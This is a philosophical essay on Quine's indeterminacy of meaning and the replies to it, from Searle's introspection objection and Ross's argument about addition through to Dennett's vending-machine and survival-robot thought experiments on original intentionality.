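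Hans-Johann Glock, another critic of Quine, also denies that indeterminacy begins at home. He thinks it is part of our concept of meaning that speakers stand in a different relation to their own meanings than other people do. He says a theory that leaves this out is no longer about meaning as we commonly understand it. Hossein Khani replies that Quine never claimed to be describing that notion and wanted to undermine it. This is fair to Quine, but giving up the common notion of meaning has a consequence that few people besides Quine would welcome. Glock (2009) explains in *Indeterminacies* that if it is pointless to ask which of two things a sentence means, it is also pointless to ask which of two things a person believes when she accepts it. We would then have to give up explaining what people do by what they believe and want, at least as a serious account of them.

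### Knowing that two expressions differ

When Ruth says that she knows what she means, she might be reporting that "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" differ in meaning for her, or that her word "rabbit" picks out whole rabbits. Searle's argument moves between these two reports, but Quine can accept the first, because a permuted interpretation preserves the difference between the expressions.

Suppose we swap each rabbit with the first minute of its life and leave everything else where it is. On the permuted interpretation, "rabbit" applies to the first minutes of rabbits' lives. "Rabbit stage", which used to apply to every stage of a rabbit's life, now applies to whole rabbits and to every stage except the first minute. As before, the two expressions never apply to the same thing, so Ruth's sentence "No rabbit is a rabbit stage" is still true. So is "Rabbits can live for years, but rabbit stages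 can't", because "can live for years" now applies to different things too.

Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, a collection of his essays, has an example from geography in which everything moves 100 miles south:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | Rome | The area 100 miles south of Rome |
| "The area 100 miles south of Rome" | The area 100 miles south of Rome | The area 200 miles south of Rome |
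| "Is a city in Italy" | Cities in Italy | Areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy |

Davidson imagines someone who protests that he means Rome by "Rome" and not the area 100 miles south of it. According to Davidson, this speaker has discovered only that he can't substitute one phrase for the other in his own language. That is true on both interpretations, since on each the two phrases refer to places 100 miles apart.

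Searle's reductio goes wrong here. Even if nothing settles what "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" apply to, it does not follow that they apply to the same things or that Ruth can't tell them apart. The mistake is understandable, because the one-word sentences "Rabbit" and "Rabbit stage" do have the same stimulus meaning. But Ruth's dispositions distinguish the two expressions in longer sentences. If someone asks her in the evening whether this is the same rabbit she saw at noon, she may say yes, but she will say no if asked whether it is the same rabbit stage. A behaviourist therefore need not deny the difference.

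Gregory answers the charge about understanding in a similar way. To follow Quine's argument, we have to see that translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" rather than "rabbit stage" affects the rest of the manual, such as how we translate "same" and the plural. We can see this while taking for granted our ordinary use of the English expressions, without first establishing what either of them refers to.

### Knowing that "rabbit" refers to rabbits

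Quine doesn't deny that Ruth knows "rabbit" refers to rabbits, so Searle's objection would fail if he restated it in terms of reference. The sentence "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is also true on the permuted interpretation, which changes what "refers to" applies to along with everything else. On that interpretation, "refers to" relates the word "rabbit" to the first minutes of rabbits' lives instead of to rabbits, and "rabbits" applies to those first minutes too. If Ruth says more emphatically that "rabbit" refers to rabbits and not to rabbit stages, this is also true on both interpretations.

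Philosophers call sentences like "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" disquotational, because they state what a word refers to by repeating it without quotation marks.

One objection is that Ruth knows more than a sentence. She also knows what she means by it, and if she can't express this in a way that no one could reinterpret, the problem may be with language rather than with her mind. Some knowledge does seem to be like this. Suppose she could talk by radio to somebody in another galaxy, but there was nothing they could both point at. She would find it very hard to explain which of her hands was the left one, because almost everything she said would still fit if her listener had left and right reversed. But there is a fact about which hand is her left, and she knows it perfectly well.

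The comparison shows that failing to communicate something does not prove that there is nothing to communicate. But Ruth knows which hand is her left because she can see and move both hands. For her to know what she means by "rabbit" in a similar way, introspection would have to reveal how her word or thought is related to rabbits. It isn't obvious that her experience would have been any different if the word or thought had been related to the first minutes of rabbits' lives instead.

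Horgan and Tienson would disagree, because they hold that we can tell such thoughts apart by what it is like to think them. Even if they are right, they have reported only a difference between two thoughts. A rival interpretation can preserve that difference by changing what both thoughts are about. To refute Quine from experience, they also need to establish the much more ambitious claim that the experience Ruth has when she thinks "rabbit" makes her thought a thought about rabbits.

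### Gregory and Hylton on where the certainty comes from

Gregory thinks he can explain Searle's certainty without accepting determinate meanings. He says that when Searle looks inward, he finds only a disposition to translate his own language word for word, so that "rabbit" always becomes "rabbit". Searle has this disposition because a perverse translation, though possible, would be extremely tedious.

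Gregory supports this by describing when people ask about meaning. A hunter who is told to spear a couple of rabbits for a feast throws his spear in the right direction without asking whether his friend wants rabbits, undetached rabbit parts or rabbit stages. People ask "What do you mean?" when they have failed to understand one another, and they stop asking when another word or an example gets the conversation going again. On Gregory's view, this restores the effective use of language without requiring them to find a determinate meaning attached to the word.

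This is a good account of what Ruth would be doing if somebody asked her to define "rabbit". It is less convincing about her thought at the window, when nobody has asked her anything and she isn't translating. If Ruth would be just as certain whether or not her word had a determinate meaning, her certainty is poor evidence that it has one. But Gregory only offers an alternative explanation of her certainty, and does not show that it is the right one.

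Gregory also tells a story that can be used against him. Two linguists have been studying the same language from opposite sides of a village, each with her own manual. They spend an evening by the campfire talking to one of the villagers, and the conversation goes well. When they compare notes afterwards, one thinks they discussed the villager's religious beliefs and the other thinks they discussed particle physics.

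The linguists could ask the villager what he thought they were discussing, but each would translate his answer with her own manual, so one would conclude that he had been talking about religion and the other, physics. A follower of Quine would say that his answer therefore settles nothing. Searle would say that the villager knew all along what he was talking about and the linguists' methods can't detect it. The story doesn't show which of them is right.

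Peter Hylton, whose work Hossein Khani discusses, defends Quine differently. On his account, speaking a language consists in having dispositions to act in certain ways, and Quine can accept that people often know what they are about to do. Ruth therefore knows what she means in the sense that she knows how she will use the word. She will apply it to the animal on the lawn and not to the fox behind the shed. Hylton adds that indeterminacy arises only when someone translates, and Ruth is using English, not translating.

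Hossein Khani objects that Quine found indeterminacy in our own language too, and thought we escape it only for practical purposes. When Quine said that two speakers use a word in the same way, he meant sameness as tested by "smoothness of dialogue". Hossein Khani is right about Quine, but his objection does less damage to Hylton than he supposes. Hylton could accept that someone might translate English perversely into English, and still maintain that Ruth can use her words without choosing a translation. The limitation of Hylton's defence is that knowing how one will use a word doesn't favour one interpretation over another, since they all fit the same use. He can explain why Ruth has no trouble using her words, but when she says she knows what "rabbit" refers to, she probably means more than that she can use the word.

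Cheng (2005), in *Must We Know What We Mean?*, also argues that Quine's thesis can hold even if we do know what we mean. He divides it into an immanent indeterminacy thesis and a transcendent one. Quine called a notion immanent when it is defined for a particular language and transcendent when it applies across languages. Ruth's knowledge that "rabbit" refers to rabbits is immanent, because she states it in English about English. It could be entirely secure even if it remained open how to match her word with words in other languages. This position is consistent, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that what Ruth knows about her word is more than a fact internal to English.

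### Why speakers are usually right about their own meanings

None of this explains why we normally take Ruth's word for what she means. Philosophers call this presumption first-person authority. Hossein Khani suggests that Quine could borrow an explanation from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. We judge what other people believe or mean from their behaviour, but we say what we ourselves believe or mean without observing our own. Anyone who learns words such as "believes" and "means" has to learn both uses, which includes learning to treat what people say about themselves as right unless there is reason to doubt it.

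Hossein Khani recommends this account because it is neutral about what meanings are, so Quine can accept it. But for the same reason, it doesn't support Searle. If we would grant Ruth authority about what she means whether or not her meanings were determinate, her authority doesn't show that they are.

Davidson thought Strawson had described first-person authority without explaining it. He found it strange that claims made without evidence should be more trustworthy than claims made with it. He also asked why we should assume "believes" means the same thing when we apply it to ourselves as when we apply it to others, given that our grounds are so different. Hossein Khani answers that a word can have a complicated rule of use without being ambiguous. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why people who follow the rule should usually be correct about themselves.

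Davidson's explanation doesn't rely on introspection, because he thought that appealing to it only raises the question of why we should see better into our own minds than into anyone else's. Suppose he says "Wagner died happy", and he and his listener both know that he holds this sentence true and that he knows what it means. It follows that he knows what he believes, but not that his listener does, because she may not know what the sentence means. The difference in what they know about his belief therefore comes from a difference in what they know about his words.

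To explain that difference, Davidson imagines two people who have no language in common and are left alone to learn to communicate. The best the speaker can do is make sounds the listener can tell apart and apply them consistently to things he believes are apparent to her. He may slip up occasionally, but it makes no sense to suppose that he is generally misapplying his words, because there is no other community of speakers whose language he could be getting wrong. Since the listener has only his use of the sounds to go on, she can't interpret him if he is too inconsistent. If she can interpret him, his words mostly mean what he intends them to mean.

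Davidson concludes that speakers could not have a language unless they usually knew what they meant. They can still misjudge how others will understand them, and he accepts that Freud's unconscious attitudes are an exception to their authority about what they think. But when Ruth has to say what makes her sentence "There is a rabbit in the garden" true, the best she can do is say that it is true if and only if there is a rabbit in the garden. This is a tautology when she says it, but if her husband says the same about her sentence, he is making a claim about her that could be false.

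Someone with first-person authority, as Davidson understands it, need not know which of several equally good interpretations is right. Davidson says that if no single interpretation is right, the speaker has nothing further to know. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Quine's thesis must abolish first-person authority. It also shows that this kind of authority can't be used to refute Quine.

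Davidson's remarks about colour show how little such authority requires. He consistently disagreed with other people about whether to call certain objects green or blue. As with the neighbour who called a hare a rabbit, there might be no way to decide whether he was mistaken or used the words differently. Either way, he says, he knows what he thinks, which is that the things he calls green are green. But anyone could say that, whatever they meant by "green". Most people would want to know whether they disagreed with others about the colour of a vase or only about a word, and Davidson's authority over his own thoughts does not help him find out.

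In one of these essays, Davidson notes that Searle finds it incomprehensible that two quite different interpretations of the same thought could both be correct. Davidson thinks grammar has misled philosophers who think this way. When we say Ruth believes that there is a rabbit in the garden, we seem to relate her to an object, the content of her belief, which her mind somehow grasps. Two different contents would then have to belong to two different beliefs. Davidson thinks there is no such object in her mind, any more than a warm room contains the number we use to state its temperature.

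But Searle can say that Ruth's thought is about the rabbits in the garden and nothing else, without positing an object inside her mind. Davidson's point about grammar doesn't show that this is false.

### Are there facts that only the speaker can know?

Searle's best answer is that his critics have counted only public facts. They have shown that everything Ruth says and does fits several interpretations. This makes her meaning indeterminate only if nothing else about her could make one of them correct. *Objections to Quine* points out that Quine assumed from the start that nothing else could. Davidson's argument about reference has a similar gap. He says that all the evidence for interpreting a language must come from whole sentences, because only sentences have a use in communication. Searle can accept that this limits what interpreters can find out but deny that it limits what speakers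 mean.

Hossein Khani replies on Quine's behalf that giving up behaviourism about language would mean admitting facts beyond the physical ones, and would wreck Quine's philosophy. But Searle was not trying to save Quine's philosophy. He also holds that consciousness is a biological feature of the brain, so he would not agree that facts beyond behaviour are facts beyond the physical world.

Another of Hossein Khani's arguments relies on Quine's principle that we should not posit things of some kind unless we can say when two of them are the same. We can say this for physical objects, which are the same if they occupy exactly the same space at the same times. Two sentences have the same meaning if they are correct translations of each other, but according to Quine there is no fact about which translations are correct. So we should not posit meanings. The argument is valid enough, but it depends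 on the indeterminacy of translation, which Searle disputes.

Searle is therefore entitled to reject Quine's restriction to public facts. It is less clear that he has found a fact that settles what a speaker means. Gregory complains that Searle never describes the difference he claims to introspect. That alone is not a serious objection, because people can know that they have headaches without being able to say what a headache is. But a headache doesn't have to be about anything. If Ruth's thought is about rabbits, it is related in some way to animals outside her, and she could be as sure of the thought as she is of a headache without knowing what makes it about them. Searle could say that a conscious thought has this relation to rabbits built into it. That would be a theory of what gives thoughts their content, and Ruth's certainty that she means rabbits by "rabbit" would not be enough to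 establish it.

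## Whether denying determinate thought defeats itself

If denying that thought is determinate were self-defeating, like saying aloud that one cannot speak, the denial would itself be a determinate thought. We would then know that some thoughts are determinate without relying on Ruth's certainty about what she means. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), the American philosopher James Ross argued along these lines about thinking in logic and arithmetic.

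### Ross's argument

Ross wanted to show that some thinking is not wholly physical:

1. Some thinking is determinate among incompatible functions.
2. No physical process is determinate among incompatible functions.
3. So some thinking is not a wholly physical process.

A function here is a rule that gives a result for each set of inputs, as addition gives 5 for 2 and 3. Ross also counts forms of inference as functions, such as modus ponens, which takes us from "If p, then q" and "p" to "q". Two functions are incompatible if they give different results for some set of inputs. Ruth's thinking is determinate among such functions if, for example, she is adding and not carrying out a function incompatible with addition.

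To support the claim about thinking, Ross says that a person who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that, barring mistakes, would have given her 44 for 22 and 22, and the right sum for any other pair. Someone who guesses 22 gets the same answer but hasn't added. Similarly, someone who reasons by modus ponens reasons in a way that could never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Ross concludes that it must be settled whether she is following modus ponens or some rule that sometimes leads from truth to falsehood.

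Ross supports the claim about physical processes with Kripke's "quus", a function that matches addition only while both numbers are below 57. A calculator that has handled only numbers below 57 may have been adding or "quadding". Testing it on larger numbers would rule out Kripke's function but not every such function. Ross describes another that gives the ordinary sum for the next 10⁴⁰ years and the sum plus one after that.

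| Numbers entered | Addition | Quaddition | Ross's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 15, today | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 68 and 57, today | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 68 and 57, after 10⁴⁰ years | 125 | 5 | 126 |

No calculator will last long enough to show whether it was adding or carrying out Ross's function. Ross thinks the late results, where the two functions would differ, only illustrate the problem, because even when the machine gives 27 today, nothing about it makes that result a sum. He concludes that the machine never really adds, but only "adds the way puppets walk".

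The philosopher Peter Dillard replied to Ross in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) and *Ross revisited* (2014). He thinks Ross has shown only that we can't tell from the physical facts which function someone is carrying out. When a cell divides by mitosis, each new nucleus gets a copy of the cell's chromosomes. Dillard imagines "schmitosis", which does the same for a vast number of divisions and then produces different chromosomes. A cell's behaviour so far fits both processes, but we don't conclude that there is no fact about which one it is undergoing, or that mitosis isn't physical.

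Edward Feser, who defends Ross, replies in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (2017) that mitosis is a poor comparison because it has no meaning. But as the physicist Robert Oerter points out, Ross's argument is about which function a process carries out, not what the process means. So the comparison seems fair, at least against the argument as Ross states it.

Oerter adds that, quantum effects aside, all the physical facts about a machine determine what it would do with any input, including inputs it never receives. If a wire is about to burn out and make a calculator give the wrong answer, we could predict this from a sufficiently detailed description. Oerter says the calculator would then be carrying out something like quaddition. But every calculator eventually breaks or runs out of digits, so by this standard none of them adds. We would normally say a calculator with a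 burnt-out wire was built to add and has malfunctioned, but we can't tell which results are malfunctions from a complete list of what it would do.

Anyone who accepts Dillard's or Oerter's reply can say that people really do add and that adding is a physical process. This would block Ross's conclusion that thought is immaterial but leave thought determinate. Oerter's other objection bears more directly on determinacy. He asks why Ross's reasoning about calculators doesn't apply equally to a woman called Hilda, who will also work out only finitely many sums. Feser answers that it would apply only if Hilda were purely physical, which Ross denies. This clears Ross of inconsistency, but Hilda's answers, like the calculator's, don't show which function she is carrying out, so Ross needs some other reason to believe that she really adds.

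### The cost of saying that nobody adds

Ross holds that thought is determinate because he finds the alternative absurd. He imagines an opponent who says that people, like calculators, only simulate addition, and that this is no stranger than there being no perfect triangles. Ross calls the cost of this position "astronomical". In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Feser (2013) develops four objections to the position from Ross's paper.

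The simplest argument against denying determinate thought is that it is wildly implausible that people have been mistaken every time they thought they were adding. This appeals to common sense but doesn't show that the opponent contradicts himself. It also depends on how strict our standard for adding is. Accountants would get the same totals whether they added or only simulated adding, and a reader who commented on Oerter's *What Does Ross Say?* (2013) suggests that if people and calculators only simulate addition, then simulated addition is all we need.

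Feser also says that philosophers such as Quine rely on natural science, which relies on mathematics and logic, which presuppose determinate thought. The last step needs more support. Engineers need the theorems they use to be true and their calculations to be correct, but it is not obvious that they also need there to be a fact about whether they were adding or computing a function that gives a different result after 10⁴⁰ years.

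A more serious objection is that if nobody ever reasons validly, then the arguments for indeterminacy aren't valid either. Feser says that even if the opponent's view were true, nobody could be rationally justified in believing it. This would be a good reason not to believe the view, but it wouldn't prove the view false. Someone may be too drunk to weigh evidence even if she can't competently judge that she is.

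If Ross is right, Feser's last objection proves more, namely that the denial of determinate thought is false whenever anyone makes it. To deny that we ever add, the opponent must understand what adding would be. Ross says that defining a function is already determinate thinking, so anyone who defines addition in order to deny that we do it has already thought determinately. The same goes for someone who says that we might only be simulating addition.

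### Can an argument be valid without a single interpretation?

Dillard answers the objection about valid reasoning by separating logic from psychology. In a passage Feser quotes, Dillard says that whether one sentence of a formal language follows from others has no more to do with human thinking than photosynthesis in ferns has to do with Tasmanian devils. Feser accepts that there may be facts about what follows from what, but he worries that if thought is indeterminate, no fact would make anyone's thinking conform to modus ponens rather than to some invalid rule.

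But the denier's arguments can be valid even if no such fact exists. Suppose a modified version of modus ponens agrees with the original when the sentences have fewer than a million words, and otherwise permits any conclusion. Ruth reasons that if it is raining then the lawn is wet, that it is raining, and so that the lawn is wet. Her inference fits both rules. Perhaps nothing she has ever done settles which one she follows, but either way she can't have gone from truth to falsehood here.

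Ross concedes in a footnote that a valid inference is also a case of various invalid forms, such as "P, therefore C". He requires only that it be determinately a case of some valid form. Ruth's inference meets this requirement, because modus ponens restricted to sentences of fewer than a million words is a valid form, and her inference is a case of it under either rule. The same is true of the inferences in books about indeterminacy, since their sentences are all shorter than a million words.

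Ross could object that this takes for granted what "if" means in short sentences. But the rival interpretations have to fit the way people use "if", which includes accepting that the lawn is wet once they accept Ruth's premises. When Quine's followers produce a rival interpretation by exchanging what words refer to, every sentence also keeps its truth conditions, so the same conclusions still follow from the same premises. An argument can therefore be valid without having a unique interpretation, as long as it is valid on every interpretation that fits how people use the words.

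This reply depends on agreement in use, which Dillard explains in a less promising way. He suggests that we can count people as asserting and understanding things in a minimal sense if they don't provoke "bizarreness reactions", such as blank stares. Feser replies that students find it bizarre to argue that either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue, that 2 + 2 is not 5, and that the sky is therefore blue, even though the argument is valid. Many people will also nod at the invalid argument that if it is raining then the streets are wet, that the streets are wet, and that it is therefore raining. The streets may be wet because somebody washed them.

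Feser's examples show that validity is not the same as what people find acceptable. They are weaker against the reply about rival interpretations, which uses agreement only to limit which interpretations are eligible, not to define validity. Feser also objects that stares and nods are as open to interpretation as words. Perhaps they are, but people can coordinate without settling on a unique interpretation of one another. If Ruth asks her husband for 12 eggs for the kitchen and 15 for the market, and he brings 27, they have cooperated whatever function either of them used.

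Feser objects that anyone who denies determinate thought must already grasp what he denies. Searle similarly objected that we could not understand Quine's thesis if it were true, and the same reply is available in both cases. "Addition is not quaddition" remains true if we reinterpret the two words by swapping their functions throughout, so the denier can use both words to state his thesis even if nothing settles which function each one refers to.

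Ross would say that nobody can distinguish two functions in thought without having each determinately in mind. He may be right, but this is the claim he set out to prove, so he cannot assume it to show that denying it is incoherent. He also has to explain how any state of a finite thinker, immaterial or not, could determine the results of infinitely many sums.

### Boghossian on irrealism about content

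The American philosopher Paul Boghossian makes a different charge of incoherence in *The Status of Content* (1990). His target is irrealism about content, the view that no facts make our claims about what sentences and thoughts mean true. An irrealist can be an error theorist, who thinks that all such claims are false, or a non-factualist, who thinks that they do not state facts in the first place. *Content and Justification*, a review of Boghossian's collected papers, describes his argument as complicated. Against the error theorist, it goes roughly like this:

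1. Suppose that every claim of the form "Sentence S has the truth condition that p" is false.
2. A claim can be false only if it has a truth condition that the world fails to meet.
3. So the claims that the error theorist calls false have truth conditions.
4. But then some claims that attribute truth conditions are true, which contradicts the supposition.

The error theorist can answer that she uses "false" in a deflationary sense. In this sense, calling the sentence "Snow is green" false only says that snow is not green, and requires no theory of what gives the sentence its truth condition. Boghossian conceded that his original argument failed against this kind of error theory, but then argued that such a theory was incoherent for other reasons.

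The non-factualist can't easily adopt a deflationary view of truth. She says that claims about meaning look like statements of fact but are not, much as some philosophers say that "Stealing is wrong" only expresses disapproval. Boghossian thinks that distinguishing real statements of fact from apparent ones requires a substantial notion of truth, which applies to some grammatical statements and not to others. But whether a sentence is true depends on what it means as well as on how the world is, so if there is no fact about what "Snow is white" means, there is no fact about whether it is true. The non-factualist then has no substantial notion of truth with which to make her distinction.

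Barrio argues in *Trascendentalismo, contenido semático y verdad* (1996) that Boghossian's argument is invalid. Other critics think that we can distinguish statements of fact from other kinds of speech without a substantial notion of truth. If they are right, irrealism about content is not contradictory, though this gives us little reason to accept it.

Crispin Wright (2002), in *What Could Antirealism about Ordinary Psychology Possibly Be*, doubts more generally that anyone can coherently deny that our ordinary claims about minds are true. Consider the view that belief is a useful fiction. Treating belief as a fiction requires pretending that people have beliefs, and pretending is already a state of mind with content.

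Even if Boghossian is right, he has refuted only those who think there are no facts about content. Someone can accept facts about truth conditions, including that Ruth's sentence is true if and only if there is a rabbit in the garden, and still think that nothing settles whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or rabbit stages. Boghossian's argument gives such a person no reason to prefer either interpretation, because both make Ruth's sentence true in the same circumstances.

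### Rosenberg's denial that thoughts are about anything

Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher of science, accepts the conclusion that Boghossian considers incoherent. In *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011), he argues that a physical thing cannot by itself be about another physical thing. A red octagonal road sign means "stop" only because people interpret it that way. If the neurons involved in a thought about Paris also needed something to interpret them, that would have to be more neurons, which would need interpreting too. Rosenberg concludes that thoughts are not about anything.

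He accepts that our thoughts seem to be about the world, but says introspection creates this illusion, much as a rapid series of still pictures in a film looks like continuous movement. On his account, the brain stores and uses information without having thoughts about the world, but the images and silent words that pass through our minds give us the impression that we have such thoughts.

If Rosenberg is right, his own book isn't about anything either. He says readers shouldn't take it as a set of statements. It is supposed to rearrange their neural circuits, replacing bad information with better information, as one might correct a map.

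But a map is correct only if it is a map of somewhere. If the information in a reader's brain can be accurate or inaccurate about Paris, something in the brain is about Paris in a minimal sense, even if it is not a sentence. If it can't, Rosenberg can't say that his book corrects its readers, only that it changes them. He could still be right that brains contain nothing like sentences, but that is a much less startling conclusion.

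Rosenberg's appeal to an illusion raises a further problem, because we normally explain an illusion as things seeming one way when they are really another. When a film seems to show movement, the viewer's experience represents something as moving. If nothing in our minds is about anything, introspection can't misrepresent our thoughts as being about Paris. He could replace the illusion with a tendency to say and do certain things, but he would then have to explain what makes the tendency a mistake.

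### How much determinacy must a critic accept?

Someone who thinks that introspection exaggerates how determinate our thoughts are doesn't face the same problem. She can say that Ruth is wrong to judge that her own thought has exactly one correct interpretation. Ruth's judgement needs enough content to be false, but it can have that much without having exactly one correct interpretation itself.

The charge of self-defeat is more worrying for Quine's view about whole sentences. If translators may disagree about the truth conditions of theoretical sentences, they may also disagree about those of "Translation is indeterminate", and on some acceptable translation it might mean something quite different. This isn't an outright contradiction, because Quine would take his own words at face value, but he would be claiming much less about the world than he seems to intend. Critics who question only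 what words refer to, and not the truth conditions of sentences, avoid this problem.

Ross hoped to extend his argument from the forms of reasoning to all thought, including judgements such as "Greeks are courageous", though he admits this is "harder to make cogent". He says a person who asserts something can't be halfway between two incompatible forms of thought. But if Ruth says there is a rabbit in the garden and her husband says there isn't, they contradict each other whether their words refer to rabbits or to rabbit stages. They can even settle the dispute by searching the garden, without deciding which their words referred to.

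## Dennett's vending machine and the denial of original meaning

A road sign has what philosophers call derived intentionality, because its content comes from somebody else's purposes or interpretations. A state has original intentionality if its content doesn't come from anyone else. Many philosophers think that signs, books and computers have only the derived kind, while human thoughts have the original kind. Dennett argued that human thoughts, too, have only derived intentionality.

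There is a short argument that something must have original intentionality. The blog post *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009) quotes the American philosopher John Haugeland, who compares derived content to the image in a photocopy. One photocopy may be made from another, but eventually there must be an original. Likewise, if signs get their content from thoughts, and thoughts get theirs from something else, that series must end somewhere. Dennett thought it ended in natural selection.

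### A coin detector moves to Panama

Dennett's main example, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is a soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters. He calls it a two-bitser, since "two bits" is American slang for a quarter. A quarter normally puts the machine's coin detector into a physical state that Dennett labels Q. Some metal slugs do too, and the machine's owners call these cases mistakes. But slugs and quarters affect the detector by the same physical laws. We call it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector only because its designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters.

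Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints used the same stock for US quarters and for the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984. People can easily tell the two coins apart by their designs, but standard vending machines can't. The machine works in Panama without adjustment, although its owners there want it to accept quarter-balboas rather than US quarters.

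| Coin inserted | State of the detector | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Q | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Q | Mistake | Correct |
| Slug that fools the detector | Q | Mistake | Mistake |

Dennett then asks what happens when somebody in Panama inserts the first quarter-balboa, after the machine has spent ten years accepting quarters. Has the machine correctly detected a quarter-balboa, or has it mistaken one for a quarter, as if from habit? Looking inside wouldn't settle the question. Even if the machine had a counter that stood at 1,435,792 when it left the United States, and the new coin moved it on by one, we couldn't tell from the number which kind of coin the machine was now counting.

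Dennett follows the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains content by biological function, in saying that the answer depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is its function from the first coin onwards. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones will mean something once people see it is useful and adopt it. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about what state Q means. Few of his opponents would disagree, because they think an artifact's states don't really mean anything.

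### Jones and the schmorses

Dennett's opponents disagree with him when he says the same about people. Suppose Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Another planet, Twin Earth, is exactly like ours except that it has schmorses instead of horses, and only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell them apart. Somebody takes Jones to Twin Earth and shows him a schmorse. Does he wrongly believe that he is seeing a horse, or correctly believe, for the first time, that he is seeing a schmorse? We can't tell from what he says, because the people of Twin Earth call schmorses "horses".

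Many philosophers feel sure that Jones must really have one belief or the other, or perhaps neither after such a disturbance, whether or not anyone can discover which. Dennett takes this conviction as the mark of a belief in original intentionality, and he lists who holds it:

- The believers are Searle, Kripke, Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and Tyler Burge, along with Roderick Chisholm, Thomas Nagel, Karl Popper and John Eccles.
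- The sceptics are Quine, Davidson, Millikan, Haugeland, Wilfrid Sellars, Richard Rorty, Robert Stalnaker, Paul and Patricia Churchland, and Dennett himself. He adds Douglas Hofstadter, Marvin Minsky and almost everyone else in artificial intelligence.

Dennett admitted that he first drew this division too simply, to provoke a response. Even the revised lists group together people who disagree about a good deal. Haugeland is among the sceptics, though he gave the photocopy argument, and Millikan thinks that most human thoughts have fairly definite contents. A believer in original intentionality also need not think that every thought is determinate. Bennett (1993) points out in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that even a strict follower of Descartes could accept that some thoughts are vague.

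The obvious complaint is that Dennett assumes what the case of Jones should prove. His opponents agreed about the two-bitser only because it is a machine. They don't accept that Jones is like it in the relevant way, and a parallel story about Jones gives them no reason to.

Dennett acknowledged that he couldn't hope to refute the opposing tradition in one chapter, and that his thought experiments could motivate his view without establishing it. Williams and Barwich, in *Science as Intuition Pump*, describe his general method as testing intuitions and adjusting them in light of empirical findings. An example can be useful in such a method without proving anything. Replying to Bennett in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) said he had chosen an extremely simple mechanism so that nobody would dispute what to say about it. He argued that anyone who believes in deeper facts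 about more sophisticated cases should say which features of those cases bring new principles into play.

That request is reasonable, but his opponents have a reply. Jones remembers horses, and he can wonder whether the animal outside is the same kind as the ones he used to ride. On a tracking theory of content, his first thought on Twin Earth is about horses because his earlier thoughts of this kind arose from dealings with horses. It becomes hard to say what he is thinking about only after he has had many dealings with schmorses too. If so, Jones's thoughts may be indeterminate for a while, but this is no reason to think Ruth's are, since she has never changed planets.

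### A robot built to last until 2401

One could also answer Dennett by saying that people are far more complicated than vending machines. So he imagines a much more complicated machine.

Suppose you want to experience the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for over 400 years, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. You could put it in a fixed installation with a good supply of water and sunlight, but then it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a freeway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and avoid danger.

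Since you will be unconscious, the robot will have to make its own plans. It may have to compete with other robots for energy, or form alliances with them. It will adopt its own goals, some of which may take a century to achieve, and another robot might persuade it to abandon you for a different cause. To manage all this, it will almost certainly need to monitor its internal states and be able to report on them. Dennett thinks we should take seriously its confident statements about what those states mean, because they are probably the best evidence we could easily get. He wrote this decades before language models began to produce fluent reports about themselves.

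If artifacts have only derived intentionality, then so does the robot, however well it plans and talks. Dennett then applies this argument to humans. The biologist Richard Dawkins described animals as survival machines for their genes. We can ignore our genes' interests, much as the robot can abandon its sleeper, but we exist because bodies like ours helped genes to spread. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is derived because someone built it to protect a sleeper, ours is derived too. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) quotes a passage in which he compares a shopping list in the head with one on paper and says that neither has intrinsic intentionality.

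One could resist by allowing that the robot could have original intentionality. Dretske told Dennett that an artifact might acquire it by learning, though it would have none when first made. If repeated encounters with fuel train one of the robot's inner states to respond to fuel, the state's function comes from the robot's own history, not from its makers' wishes. Dennett borrowed Fodor's reply that the state can misrepresent something only after it has acquired its meaning, and that nothing marks the moment when training ends. This reply is not very strong, since people become adults even though nothing marks the moment when childhood ends. Dennett's better reply is that if trial and error during a lifetime can give a state its function, natural selection, which is trial and error over many generations, should be able to do the same.

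Dennett describes what the robot does but doesn't say whether it has experiences. Philosophers who think that consciousness gives thoughts their content can argue that Ruth differs from the robot in having experiences. But her confidence that she is thinking about a rabbit doesn't support their claim, because the robot would report its own states just as confidently.

### Can natural selection give thoughts their meaning?

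The sleeper wants to survive and builds the robot to do so, but genes don't want anything. Dennett admits that it is embarrassing to derive our thoughts from purposes that genes have only figuratively. He answers that the real source is natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing, but there are still reasons why some designs succeeded and others didn't. For example, hearts spread because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. Dennett thinks Haugeland's series should end with such a process, since it doesn't need a mind to give it content.

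Adams and Aizawa (2006), in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, find four claims in one of Dennett's papers on the subject:

1. People have no original intentionality.
2. All the intentionality that people do have is derived.
3. The two kinds of intentionality are not really distinct.
4. Nothing at all has original intentionality.

They argue that he fails to establish any of these claims about thoughts. The claims also seem to conflict. If there is no distinction between the two kinds of intentionality, it is hard to see how humans could have only one.

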